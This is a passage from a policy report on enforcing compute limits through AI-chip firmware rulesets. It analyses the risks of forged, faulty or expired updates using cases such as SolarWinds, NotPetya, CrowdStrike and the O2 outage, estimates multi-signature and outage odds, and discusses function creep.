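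SolarWinds notified roughly 33,000 Orion customers, SecurityWeek reported in December 2020. Up to 18,000 had downloaded an affected version, but the company later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100. SolarWinds based that estimate on a sample of internet address lookups and says it is consistent with government estimates. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. GAO describes the main purpose as espionage but notes that the intruders could have used their access far more destructively.

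For sabotage of AI chips, the 18,000 Orion downloads are a more relevant figure than the 100 break-ins. Orion customers were safe if they had not installed the download, or if their server had no internet connection through which the backdoor could contact the intruders. A false ruleset could stop a chip without contacting the attacker, so disconnecting the chip would not protect it. An owner who never installed updates would lose the use of the chip anyway.

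No court held a trial on whether SolarWinds was responsible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief in October 2023, but it dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot sue again on the same claims, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

### NotPetya and later hijacked updates

NotPetya was destructive malware that attackers released through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. The Slovak security company ESET found a backdoor in at least three M.E.Doc updates from April, May and June 2017, and concluded that the attackers probably had access to the program's source code. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but scrambled data in a way that victims could not reverse, even if they paid.

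The malware then spread by itself, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, and soon reached companies far from Ukraine. At Merck, an American drug maker, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes, according to a New Jersey appeals court's 2023 ruling in the company's dispute with its insurers. It eventually infected more than 40,000 of Merck's machines, and the company put its losses at $1.4 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Tom Bossert, a former White House security adviser, told *Wired* in 2018 that losses worldwide were about $10 billion.

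The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, but Russia denied responsibility. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The White House had described NotPetya as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, yet the Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack on the day NotPetya struck.

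Every chip that trusted the same approvers would accept a false ruleset with valid signatures, so the ruleset would not need to spread from chip to chip as NotPetya did, and it could not if each chip checked signatures properly. A state that sabotaged a rival's chips with a false ruleset could also endanger its own, unless it kept the file away from them or wrote a condition into the rules that spared them. A narrow policy language therefore offers some protection against people who steal keys, as well as against approvers. If the language cannot refer to owners or locations, and a new interpreter needs more signatures than a new ruleset, a thief with only enough keys to change the rules would find it harder to limit the attack to chosen chips.

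More recent attackers have been more selective. In February 2026, the developer of Notepad++, a popular text editor, disclosed that attackers had compromised the company hosting its website. Starting in June 2025, they had redirected selected users' update requests to their own servers. Several researchers suspected a group working for the Chinese state. The program's updater had not checked downloads strictly enough, so the attackers could deliver malicious files just by controlling distribution. On a chip that checked signatures properly, the same attackers could only have withheld updates.

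In January 2026, attackers took control of an update server at the Indian antivirus company eScan and used it to send customers a malicious update. According to the security companies Morphisec and Kaspersky, the update blocked further updates to the antivirus program, so affected customers needed a manual repair. An attacker who disabled AI chips would also have reason to block repairs, and could do so by replacing the approvers' public keys.

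### Stolen certificates at Nvidia and a flawed check at AMD

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and published some of it, including two of the company's code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted certain old certificates for drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. Researchers soon found malware that other criminals had signed with the stolen certificates. These were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the group obtained the keys for firmware on Nvidia's AI chips.

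Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. Nvidia had already lifted this limit on one card by mistake in March 2021, when it released a driver containing code meant for internal development. Users who wanted to mine on that card didn't have to forge anything. Approvers of chip rules would likewise have to guard test versions they signed for their own engineers.

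The expired certificates also show how hard it is to withdraw a stolen key. A chip loaded with the approvers' public keys at the factory will trust each key until an update removes it. An owner who planned to use a stolen key would put off that update as long as possible. A chip kept in storage since before the theft would still accept signatures made with the stolen key.

In February 2025, AMD disclosed that some of its processors did not properly verify the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out commands. Google researchers had found that someone with administrator access to a machine did not need a stolen key to load microcode that AMD had never approved. The flaw affected several generations of processors, and AMD issued updates to fix it. Petrie and Aarne cite it as an example of the weaknesses that researchers sometimes find in the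 protected computing environments of high-performance processors.

An owner trying to escape chip rules would have administrator access by default. If AI chips had a similar flaw, requiring five signatures instead of one would not help, because the chip would accept a file with no genuine signature. The owner would have no reason to install the repair. On a verification-only chip, others could see from its attestation that the repair was missing, unless the flaw also let the owner falsify the attestation.

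### How much shared signing helps

The flexHEG design requires several approvers to sign an update, so that the theft of one key is not enough. Suppose there are five approvers, any three of whom can authorise an update, and that each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen over some period. The chance that thieves obtain at least three keys is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

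or about 0.12 per cent. With a single approver it would be 5 per cent, more than 40 times as high.

If all five approvers sign files from one shared build system, and that system has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, the total chance of a false update rises to about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the build system. All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured such risks for a group of states, but they can be used to compare safeguards.

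| Arrangement | Chance of a false update (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Three of five signatures, with no risk from the build | 0.12% |
| Three of five signatures and a shared build system | 2.1% |
| Four of five signatures and a shared build system | 2.0% |
| Three of five signatures, with each approver building the file separately | 0.30% |
| The same, plus a 1% chance that everyone misses a malicious change in the source code | 1.3% |

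Requiring a fourth signature barely lowers the attacker's total chance of success, because an attacker who compromises the shared build system gets all the signatures anyway. It would also let any two approvers block an urgent repair. Separate builds help much more, because the attacker then has to succeed against three approvers individually. If the chance of stealing an approver's key is 5 per cent and the chance of compromising that approver's build system is 2 per cent, the attacker has a 6.9 per cent chance of success against each one.

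The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent. If all five approvers kept their keys in the same type of security device, and there were a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposed every key, the chance of a successful theft would rise from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor. The processor would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting updates, which would make it harder for an approver to secretly sign both. But if every approver used the same design, one flaw could expose all the keys, and perhaps defeat the checks on the AI chips as well.

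Lifetime extensions are an easier target for an owner who only wants to avoid a stricter limit. Under the same assumptions, a thief would have about a 23 per cent chance of being able to forge an extension if one signature out of five were enough to extend the current rules, and about a 2.3 per cent chance if two were needed. A forged extension cannot remove the limit of 10^26, but it can stop the reduction to 5 × 10^25 from taking effect on the thief's chips.

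Several approvers can authorise a file by signing it separately or by jointly producing a single signature, called a threshold signature. Petrie and Aarne's procedure counts separate signatures. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on the custody of digital assets, points out that approvers who sign separately can use different signature methods and change them one at a time by replacing keys. Changing the method for a threshold signature requires a new joint procedure for creating keys and a new security analysis.

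This flexibility could matter because a powerful quantum computer might break today's common signature methods. Petrie and Aarne recommend methods designed to resist such an attack. During the transition, however, a group that mixes old and new methods is only as secure as the weakest method in use. A thief who already had two of the three required keys could forge the last signature by targeting any remaining approver who still used the old method.

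### Independent builds

To compare their results, the approvers need reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a date that the compiler writes into the file. Engineers have to remove these differences so that any that remain indicate error or tampering. Each approver would then compile the update on its own computers and sign only if the fingerprints matched.

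Since the attack, SolarWinds has built its software in three separate environments, with different login credentials for each, and compared the results. To go undetected, an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. But one company still runs them all, so a dishonest manager or a weakness in company-wide systems might affect every copy. Rival states would have more reason to keep their build systems separate.

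Matching builds do not help if the build tools are compromised. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture that a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiled, and into later versions of itself, with no trace in the source code of either. If all the approvers used such a compiler, their files would match and all contain the backdoor. They could reduce the risk by checking the compiler against a second one with a different origin.

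Separate builds also don't protect against a malicious change in the source code, because every approver would compile the same change. The last row of the table shows how quickly this risk can become most of the total. Reviewers are more likely to find such a change in a small program with simple rules, so a limited policy language also protects against attackers.

Outsiders could also repeat the build, unless the firmware contained the secret questions for the example rule's safety test. Engineers could avoid this problem by delivering the test data in a separate file and putting only the file's fingerprint in the firmware.

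### Protecting the check on the chip

Separate builds and shared signing do not protect a chip that accepts files it should reject. Petrie and Aarne describe physical attacks that disturb a chip's power supply during the signature check so that an unauthorised file passes. A common defence is to repeat the important steps and compare the results. An attacker could also alter the guarantee processor during manufacture, for example to make it accept an extra key.

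To catch such alterations, Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for extensive testing. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If 10,000 devices were altered, the sample would almost certainly include one, but if only one were altered, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who needs thousands of unlocked chips for a large training run, but poorly against a spy who needs one device to copy a model. It also works only if the testers can recognise the alteration.

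Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to lift the limit. But this makes sabotage easier, because either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a different answer. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk and mention using three processors, with the device following any two that agree. The third would need a manufacturer that neither bloc controlled, which may be hard to find if the world is divided into two blocs.

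### Public update logs

A public update log lists every update that chips may install. Each new entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so nobody can delete or alter an old entry without being noticed. A chip would accept an update only if it came with proof that its fingerprint was in the log. A thief with three stolen keys would then have to publish the forged update before using it, and the approvers would see an entry they had not signed.

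Websites already use a similar system. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, record the certificates they issue in public logs. In 2015, Google discovered from such a log that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. The log did not prevent this, but it exposed the problem, and Google then demanded that Symantec log all its certificates.

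For AI chips, a log would be most useful against an owner who wanted to evade the rules in secret. The approvers might not be able to stop the owner from installing a forged update, but other states would know the update existed and could respond while the forbidden training run was still under way. If chips accepted only logged lifetime extensions, the log would also expose the secret extensions that Aarne and Petrie worry about.

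A forged update intended as sabotage might stop chips before anyone had read the update log. Chips could wait, say, three days after an update appeared in the log before installing it, which would give the approvers time to warn owners. But the delay would also slow down fixes for dangerous bugs, and if urgent fixes were exempt, an attacker could label a forged update as urgent.

The log's operator could also show a false version of the log to some chips and the true version to everyone else. To prevent this, independent witnesses could sign each version of the log, and chips could require several of their signatures. Chips without an internet connection could receive this proof in the same file as the update.

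Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that an approver signed an update, but it is hard to prove that an approver did not sign one. That would probably require evidence from every device that held the private key. A log makes this less of a problem if chips reject any update that isn't in it, because signing an update in secret would then be useless.

A log alone would not have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, because the company believed the altered file was genuine and would have logged it. Someone would have had to rebuild the software and find that its fingerprint did not match the one in the log. Logs let outsiders make this comparison and preserve the evidence if suspicion arises only months later.

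### Keeping the tamper response out of reach

Some versions of the flexHEG design can destroy the AI chip if someone breaks into the enclosure. If the guarantee processor could trigger this response, a forged update could destroy every chip that installed it. Petrie and colleagues therefore make the system that detects and responds to tampering self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Different parties can also design and build the two components separately, which may help states that do not trust each other.

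This protects the hardware from destruction but does not keep it running. The guarantee processor enforces the rules by blocking the AI chip, so a false ruleset could still stop every chip that accepted it. Owners could recover if the chips still accepted genuine updates, but if the false update had replaced the approvers' public keys, the chips would be useless.

Designers could add a small recovery program that no update can alter and that always accepts a repair signed with the original keys. But if an original key were stolen, the approvers could never fully revoke it, and nobody could fix a mistake in the recovery program. A baseline ruleset has the same problem.

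The separation would also have to cover indirect effects. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the enclosure's sensors could react to unusual voltages, temperatures or rates of temperature change. The guarantee processor can start and stop the AI chip's work, which affects how hot the chip gets and how quickly. False rules might therefore conceivably set off the response without any direct connection to it. Designers would have to set the sensors' thresholds beyond anything the chip's own work could produce, which would make the sensors less sensitive to a real break-in.

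## How a faulty or missing update could disable many chips at once

Many AI chips could stop working at once even if nobody attacks the update channel. The approvers might sign a faulty update that every owner then installs, or a sound update might not reach the chips before the old one expires. Similar accidents have already stopped office computers, cloud services and phone networks, and the operators or their regulators have published detailed accounts of the causes.

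### CrowdStrike: a data file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect intruders. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel and loads early in startup, so that it can catch malware that also loads early. CrowdStrike releases new program code in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between these releases, it sends out small files that describe suspicious behaviour, which an interpreter inside the program reads. CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls their content "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

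In February 2024, the company added a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because at first every rule and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the interpreter never tried to read the missing value. The new rule type passed a stress test, and four releases of rules between March and April worked normally.

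On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program had approved the file because it relied on the same mistaken definition, which listed 21 fields. On customers' machines, the interpreter was given only 20 values, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file had by then affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). This small share did great damage because it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, which crashed, restarted and crashed again (Foley, 2024, *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from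 the CrowdStrike meltdown*).

CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but this did little to help machines already caught in this loop, because Falcon loaded the copy on their disks before anyone could use them normally. The security company Reveald (2024) published instructions for starting Windows in recovery mode and deleting the file by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

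CrowdStrike stored its rules as data and used a separate interpreter to read them, the same arrangement that makes chip rules easier to check. This limits what a rule can be written to do, but a rule can still trigger an existing bug in the interpreter. Suppose a chip's interpreter can set different limits for different kinds of arithmetic, but every ruleset so far has applied to all kinds. The first update that limits only 8-bit arithmetic would run code that no chip in service had run before. A proof that the interpreter handles every possible file safely would prevent such crashes, which is another reason to keep the interpreter small.

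An error in rule data can also disable chips without crashing anything. If the interpreter counted operations in trillions, the limit of 10^26 operations would appear in the file as 10^14. If engineers later changed the interpreter to count single operations but forgot to change the number, every chip would stop after 10^14 operations, which an H100 can perform in about a tenth of a second. Reviewers who compared the old and new rulesets could miss the error because the number would be the same in both.

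### Google Cloud: blank fields copied around the world

In June 2025, a change to policy data disrupted Google's cloud services worldwide. The failure affected the online checkout of Ventrata, a Google customer, whose status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), reproduces Google's incident report in full. Google's Service Control system checks whether each request from a customer's software has permission and is within quota. On 29 May, engineers added code for further quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty part never ran during the release because no policy used it yet.

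On 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the system, which copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again wherever it ran.

Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They had built an emergency switch for the new check, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. In one of the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down its status page. Approvers would likewise need to be able to warn owners without relying on the affected chips.

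A smaller failure on 27 February 2026 involved a safety control for AI models. Google had changed the configuration of a filtering service that supports all its Gemini models, and certain requests then caused the filter to lose capacity. Customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes until engineers restored the earlier configuration, according to Google Cloud (2026).

### Why repairs would be harder on AI chips

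CrowdStrike's customers recovered by deleting the bad file, and Google's engineers recovered by switching off the new check in 2025 and restoring the old settings in 2026. Rollback protection would prevent anyone from undoing an update this way on AI chips, so the approvers would have to issue a new update with a full set of signatures. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file, but several governments that insisted on separate builds and reviews would probably need days, and if they hurried, they might approve another faulty update.

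Whenever approvers adopt a new ruleset, they could prepare for a faulty update by also preparing a copy of the old ruleset with a higher version number and leaving it one signature short. If the new rules failed, the last approver could sign the copy within minutes. But anyone who obtained the fully signed file could use it to return chips to the old limit, so approvers would need strict conditions for releasing it.

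The secure enclosure makes a faulty update harder to fix because technicians cannot reach inside to delete a file. If an update crashes the guarantee processor before it can read another one, the processor cannot install even a correctly signed repair. Designers could keep the program that installs updates separate from the one that enforces rules, so that a crash in the rules leaves the installer working. They could also have each chip keep its old firmware until the new version has run for, say, an hour. But an owner who preferred the old rules could then fake a failure by cutting the power within the hour. Designers could prevent this by locking the chip after a few such failures, but a real bug that caused repeated failures would then lock it too.

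The flexHEG procedure would limit the damage because chip owners load updates themselves, whereas Falcon fetched the bad file automatically on any susceptible machine online during those 78 minutes. If owners spread installations evenly over 90 days, about 0.06 per cent of chips would install a bad update in its first 78 minutes, and about 8 per cent in the first week. This protection depends on how owners install updates. A company with 100,000 chips would probably automate the process and might update a whole cluster on one day to avoid running mixed versions.

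### O2: a network that stopped on a fixed date

At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in software that the British mobile network O2 used to track phones as they moved. The software stopped working, and mobile data failed across the network. A security certificate is a signed file used to verify a piece of software or its owner until a set date. Engineers at the Swedish supplier Ericsson had written this one permanently into the software.

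The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* put the number at about 32 million, including customers of other brands that use O2's network, and reported that tens of millions of SoftBank customers in Japan also lost service. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* reported that some British hospital trusts and London's transport timetables also depended on the network.

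O2's engineers had no recent change to undo, because the failure began when a certificate expired. They and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in phases so that returning phones would not overload the network. bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks* mentioned unconfirmed reports from engineers that the expired certificate also blocked remote repairs, so someone had to visit each affected system. An AI chip whose update had expired would still need to accept new updates, or its owner could never unlock it.

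Ofcom found that O2 had met its legal obligations. Nobody had told the company about the built-in certificate, and its tests were not designed to find such a fault. A week-long test will miss an expiry date months away unless the testers set the clock forward. The update lifetime on AI chips would be known, but the approvers' signing equipment and build systems might contain certificates that everyone had forgotten.

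Everything Sysadmin's *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?* (2018) argues against blaming the certificate alone. It lists other possible causes, including a lack of monitoring and renewals so rare that staff never become good at them. If so, short update lifetimes have an advantage, because a procedure that approvers carry out every month is less likely to go wrong than one they carry out every two years. But a short lifetime also leaves approvers less time to recover when the procedure does go wrong.

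### How many chips a signing outage would lock

A signing outage is a period when the approvers issue neither new updates nor lifetime extensions. Broken equipment, builds that do not match, or a suspected theft of keys could cause one. An approver's deliberate refusal to sign, which a later section examines, could have the same effect on the chips.

A faulty update could also lead to a signing outage. After its June 2025 failure, Google froze all changes to Service Control and all manual policy changes until it had repaired the system. Approvers might sensibly impose a similar freeze after a bad update, but the chips would keep counting down to expiry in the meantime.

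The share of chips that an outage would lock depends on how early owners renew. Let an update last *L* days from installation, and suppose owners install the next one when *r* days remain. Each chip then repeats a cycle of *L* − *r* days, in which its remaining time falls from *L* to *r* and jumps back to *L*. If owners spread their renewals evenly, the remaining times across the whole fleet are spread evenly between *r* and *L* on any given day. An outage of *d* days locks the chips that have fewer than *d* days left when it begins. Their remaining times lie between *r* and *d*, so their share of the fleet is

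(*d* − *r*) / (*L* − *r*)

for *d* between *r* and *L*. A shorter outage locks no chips, and a longer one locks them all.

| Length of outage | 90-day lifetime, renewal at the last moment | 90-day lifetime, renewal with 30 days left | 90-day lifetime, renewal with 60 days left | 30-day lifetime, renewal with 10 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 17% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 30 days | 33% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
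| 45 days | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 days | 67% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 75 days | 83% | 75% | 50% | 100% |

With a 90-day lifetime, a 45-day outage locks half the chips if owners renew at the last moment, a quarter if they renew with 30 days left, and none if they renew with 60 days left. But renewing with 60 days left would require the approvers to issue a new update every 30 days. Owners would install about 12 updates a year instead of four, and any of them might be faulty.

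The last column uses a lifetime close to the one Aarne and Petrie suggest for the first flexHEG versions. With a lifetime this short, a month without signatures would stop every chip. The signing procedure would also be new at that stage, when it is most likely to fail.

Owners who waited until the last day to adopt a stricter limit would have no spare time if the approvers could not issue another update in time. The fleet would therefore be most fragile just after the rules were tightened.

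The formula also depends heavily on even spacing. If an update expires on a fixed calendar date instead of a set number of days after installation, all chips running it lock at the same time, as O2's and SoftBank's systems did. Counting from installation avoids this, but it lets an owner hold an update and install it only when the previous one expires, which could keep an old rule in force for up to 90 extra days. Designers could remove most of this extra time by also giving each update an installation deadline.

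An outage can bunch together renewal dates that were evenly spaced. In the example where chips renew at the last moment, half the chips lock during the 45-day outage, and that half renews on the day signing resumes. Their updates expire together 90 days later, when a one-day failure would lock half the fleet again. Operators could prevent this by renewing some of those chips early, on days chosen at random. Google promised something similar for Service Control, which now has to wait a random time between attempts to reconnect.

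If a quarter of the fleet locked, the effect on AI developers would depend on how the locked chips were distributed. If every data centre spread its renewals evenly, a quarter of the chips in each one would lock. Every large training run would then halt until engineers had rearranged the work, because the chips in a run must work in step. If each data centre instead renewed all its chips on one day, a quarter of the data centres would lose all their chips and the rest would be unaffected.

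Extending the current update's lifetime is the best remedy for most outages, because it adds no new code and needs only some of the signatures. An extension would not help if all the approvers relied on the same broken signing equipment. If the approvers had stopped signing because the current update was faulty, an extension would keep the fault in place.

### What a chip should do when its rules fail

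When a chip's ruleset expires or crashes, the chip can stop (fail closed), keep running without a valid ruleset (fail open), or fall back to limited operation. The right choice is different for a company training a frontier model than for a hospital running a finished model (inference) to read scans.

| Response | Research cluster | Hospital inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Training pauses and can resume later from a saved copy | Doctors lose the service, perhaps in the middle of treatment |
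| Fail open | The owner can exceed 10^26 operations by letting the rules expire | The service continues |
| Limited operation | Small experiments continue, but frontier training stops | The service continues if the fallback rules allow its model or its scale |

Failing closed is expensive but tolerable for the research cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 16,000 idle chips would cost about $35 million over 45 days. The company would also lose time relative to competitors whose chips still worked.

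After its outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that a broken check would no longer block customers' requests. That makes sense for quotas, since customers gain little from a few missed checks and cannot easily cause the failure themselves. But the owner of an AI chip could let the rules lapse just by not installing an update, so failing open would make compulsory updates voluntary. Failing open could work for verification-only chips, whose updates are voluntary anyway.

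Hospitals have the strongest case for limited operation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, besides work on small clusters, a baseline ruleset might always allow inference on models that authorities have confirmed to be safe. They also suggest applying the full ruleset and the approvers' veto only to chips for research and development. Chips that run finished models would have simpler rules that prevent their use for research.

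Even so, a chip cannot detect that it is serving a hospital. Many hospitals would rent computing power from a cloud company, whose chips sit in a data centre with tens of thousands of others. Those chips would not count as a small cluster unless the company could reliably cut them off from the rest. A list of approved models would also go out of date, and a hospital that had switched to a newer model would lose it when the chips fell back. A second cloud provider would not help if its chips had the same rules. Hospitals would have to ask their suppliers which chips their services depended on, because a fault several companies away can cut off a hospital's service, as happened to British trusts in 2018.

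The fallback mode also needs regular use. Otherwise its code, like Google's new quota check, would almost never run, and its first use might be on a million chips during an emergency. Operators could let the updates on a few chips expire each month to check that the fallback works and that the chips recover.

### Staged rollout and its price

CrowdStrike now sends each rule file to a small test group, then to increasingly larger groups of customers, pausing after each step to check for problems. Google promised to spread policy data gradually too, even when the business needs it everywhere almost at once. Approvers could release a new chip ruleset to 1 per cent of chips, to 10 per cent a week later, and to the rest a week after that. An update that crashed chips immediately would then disable only 1 per cent of them.

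A staged release catches only bugs that appear early and on a few chips. If the operation counter went wrong only in runs on more than 10,000 chips, a release to a small first group might never expose the bug. CrowdStrike and Google had each released their underlying code in stages without finding the fault, because no rule had yet triggered the faulty code. Every change to the rules, even one that looked small, would therefore need its own staged release.

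The approvers would also depend on owners to report problems, because flexHEG chips would disclose as little as possible, whereas CrowdStrike collects data from its customers' machines. An owner in the first group who disliked a new limit could delay the limit for everyone by exaggerating a minor fault.

The usual objection to staging is that it delays urgent fixes. CrowdStrike had skipped it for rule files because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. On AI chips, the harm from delay depends on whether owners want the fix. If a bug has stopped lawful training runs, owners will install the repair as soon as it is available, and a two-week rollout would keep some chips idle for two weeks. The approvers could avoid this by immediately releasing the repair to chips that had already stopped, since a faulty repair could do little further harm to them.

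Suppose instead that an update closes a loophole, such as the counter missing one kind of operation, which would let a developer exceed 10^26 unnoticed. The update would reveal the loophole to anyone who compared the old and new versions. Under a 90-day lifetime, though, owners who wanted to exploit it might already have almost three months to do so, and a two-week rollout would add comparatively little. Under a one-month lifetime, the rollout could extend that time by half.

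Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could also gain an advantage by quietly delaying an update until its rivals had installed a stricter ruleset, because it alone could then break the new rules. Chips could prove which version they were running, but the state could move some of them to a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit.

How much an operator could gain by updating late depends on the size of its cluster. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a common format for AI training, and large runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so they could not start and finish one during a two-week delay. A million chips could do it in about three days.

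Approvers could make staging fairer by giving the update first to 1 per cent of every owner's chips, instead of to all the chips of 1 per cent of owners. Each chip would then need a way to determine its group. If approvers could choose the groups by serial number, they could single out devices. Calculating each chip's group from its identity and an unpredictable number, drawn after the ruleset was final, would prevent anyone from choosing the groups.

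They could also install the new ruleset in stages but have it take effect everywhere on the same date. If every owner had installed the update by then, none would keep the old limit longer than another. The danger is that every chip would start using the new rule at the same moment, much as every Google region processed the blank fields within seconds. To reduce this danger, chips could first run the new rule without enforcing it and record which computations it would have stopped. Since a bug could crash the guarantee processor even in this trial, the trial would also have to begin on a small number of chips.

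## How limits on computing power could grow into controls on content and customers

Chips that enforce their rules correctly can still do harm if the people who approve those rules start using them for a new purpose. Extending a system beyond the purpose for which people accepted it is called function creep. For example, governments might accept a limit of 10^26 operations because they fear that very large models could help someone build weapons. Once chips enforce that limit, the same approvers could sign a rule about copyright or about who may rent the chips.

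### When a change counts as function creep

In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch professor of law and technology, defined function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". A change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if people treat it as routine and so don't debate it as they should. For Koops, this missing debate distinguishes function creep from ordinary innovation.

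It would be creep if a routine firmware update included a copyright check that nobody outside the approvers' offices had discussed, even if all the signatures were genuine. If the approvers published evidence that smaller models had become dangerous and lowered the limit to 5 × 10^25, that would not be creep, even if developers hated it, because the purpose would be the same. A law extending chip rules to copyright would change the purpose, but it would not be creep if parliaments debated and passed it openly. Even if the law was bad, its opponents could say so before it took effect.

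Many real changes fall between these cases. A legislature can vote openly on a provision that few members have read, and a company can announce a change to customers who have no practical way to refuse it.

### Why a second use is easier than the first

The first reason is that the initial use of a control has to be worth the cost of building and using it, while each later use only has to be worth the cost of using it. If a control costs £10 million to build and £10,000 per use, nobody would build it for a purpose worth £50,000, but once it exists, adding that purpose looks like a bargain. With AI chips the gap would be very wide, because putting the hardware into most frontier data centres would take years, while adding a new rule would take one update.

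Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, described this effect in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). In his example, a city installs street cameras on the understanding that it will not keep the recordings, then finds that keeping them costs very little. Volokh concluded that someone who likes one policy but fears the policy it could lead to may be right to oppose both. People who fear later uses of chip controls can therefore defeat a limit on dangerous AI training that would have been worth having.

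Extending a control to a new use is also easier to justify than creating one, because advocates can point to a control that already works. The people affected by the new use often had no part in negotiating the original rules. Frontier developers would fight over the terms of a 10^26 limit because it binds them, but publishers, small cloud customers and chatbot users would have no reason to take part, so the rules would lack the terms they would have asked for.

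Expansion is not inevitable, because someone has to ask for the new use and whoever controls the system has to agree or be compelled to allow it.

### A web filter, a contact-tracing app and a limit on mining

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block web pages containing images of child abuse. A charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, supplied the list of pages. In July 2011, several film studios persuaded the High Court in London that BT should use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. The judge noted that the order would merely require BT to use technology it already had for a different purpose. In October he gave BT 14 days to comply. BT had estimated the cost at about £5,000, plus about £100 for each later addition to the block.

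In 2014, the same court ordered providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods, although Parliament had passed a law on blocking sites only for copyright infringement, not for trade mark infringement. The existing filter was part of the reason for the order, which makes this a strong case of the cost mechanism. It is a weak case of creep by Koops's definition, because each extension was argued at a public hearing and the judge gave written reasons.

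Singapore's TraceTogether is closer to the definition. The government launched this phone app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19, and in June a minister promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under their general powers. They had already done so in a murder case. Neither the app nor the law had changed, but the public, most of whom had joined the scheme by then, had not known that these powers covered the data. After protests, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

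A third precedent is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and perform them at about half speed. Mining was lawful in most countries, but miners were buying up cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have, and Nvidia was launching a separate line of chips for miners. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of three other cards. Nvidia announced the restriction in advance, labelled the affected cards and did not change cards it had already sold, so this was not function creep. But it shows that a chip maker can single out one lawful kind of computation for commercial reasons, without involving a court or legislature. With compulsory updates, Nvidia could have applied the same limit to cards that people already owned.

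### Controls that did not expand

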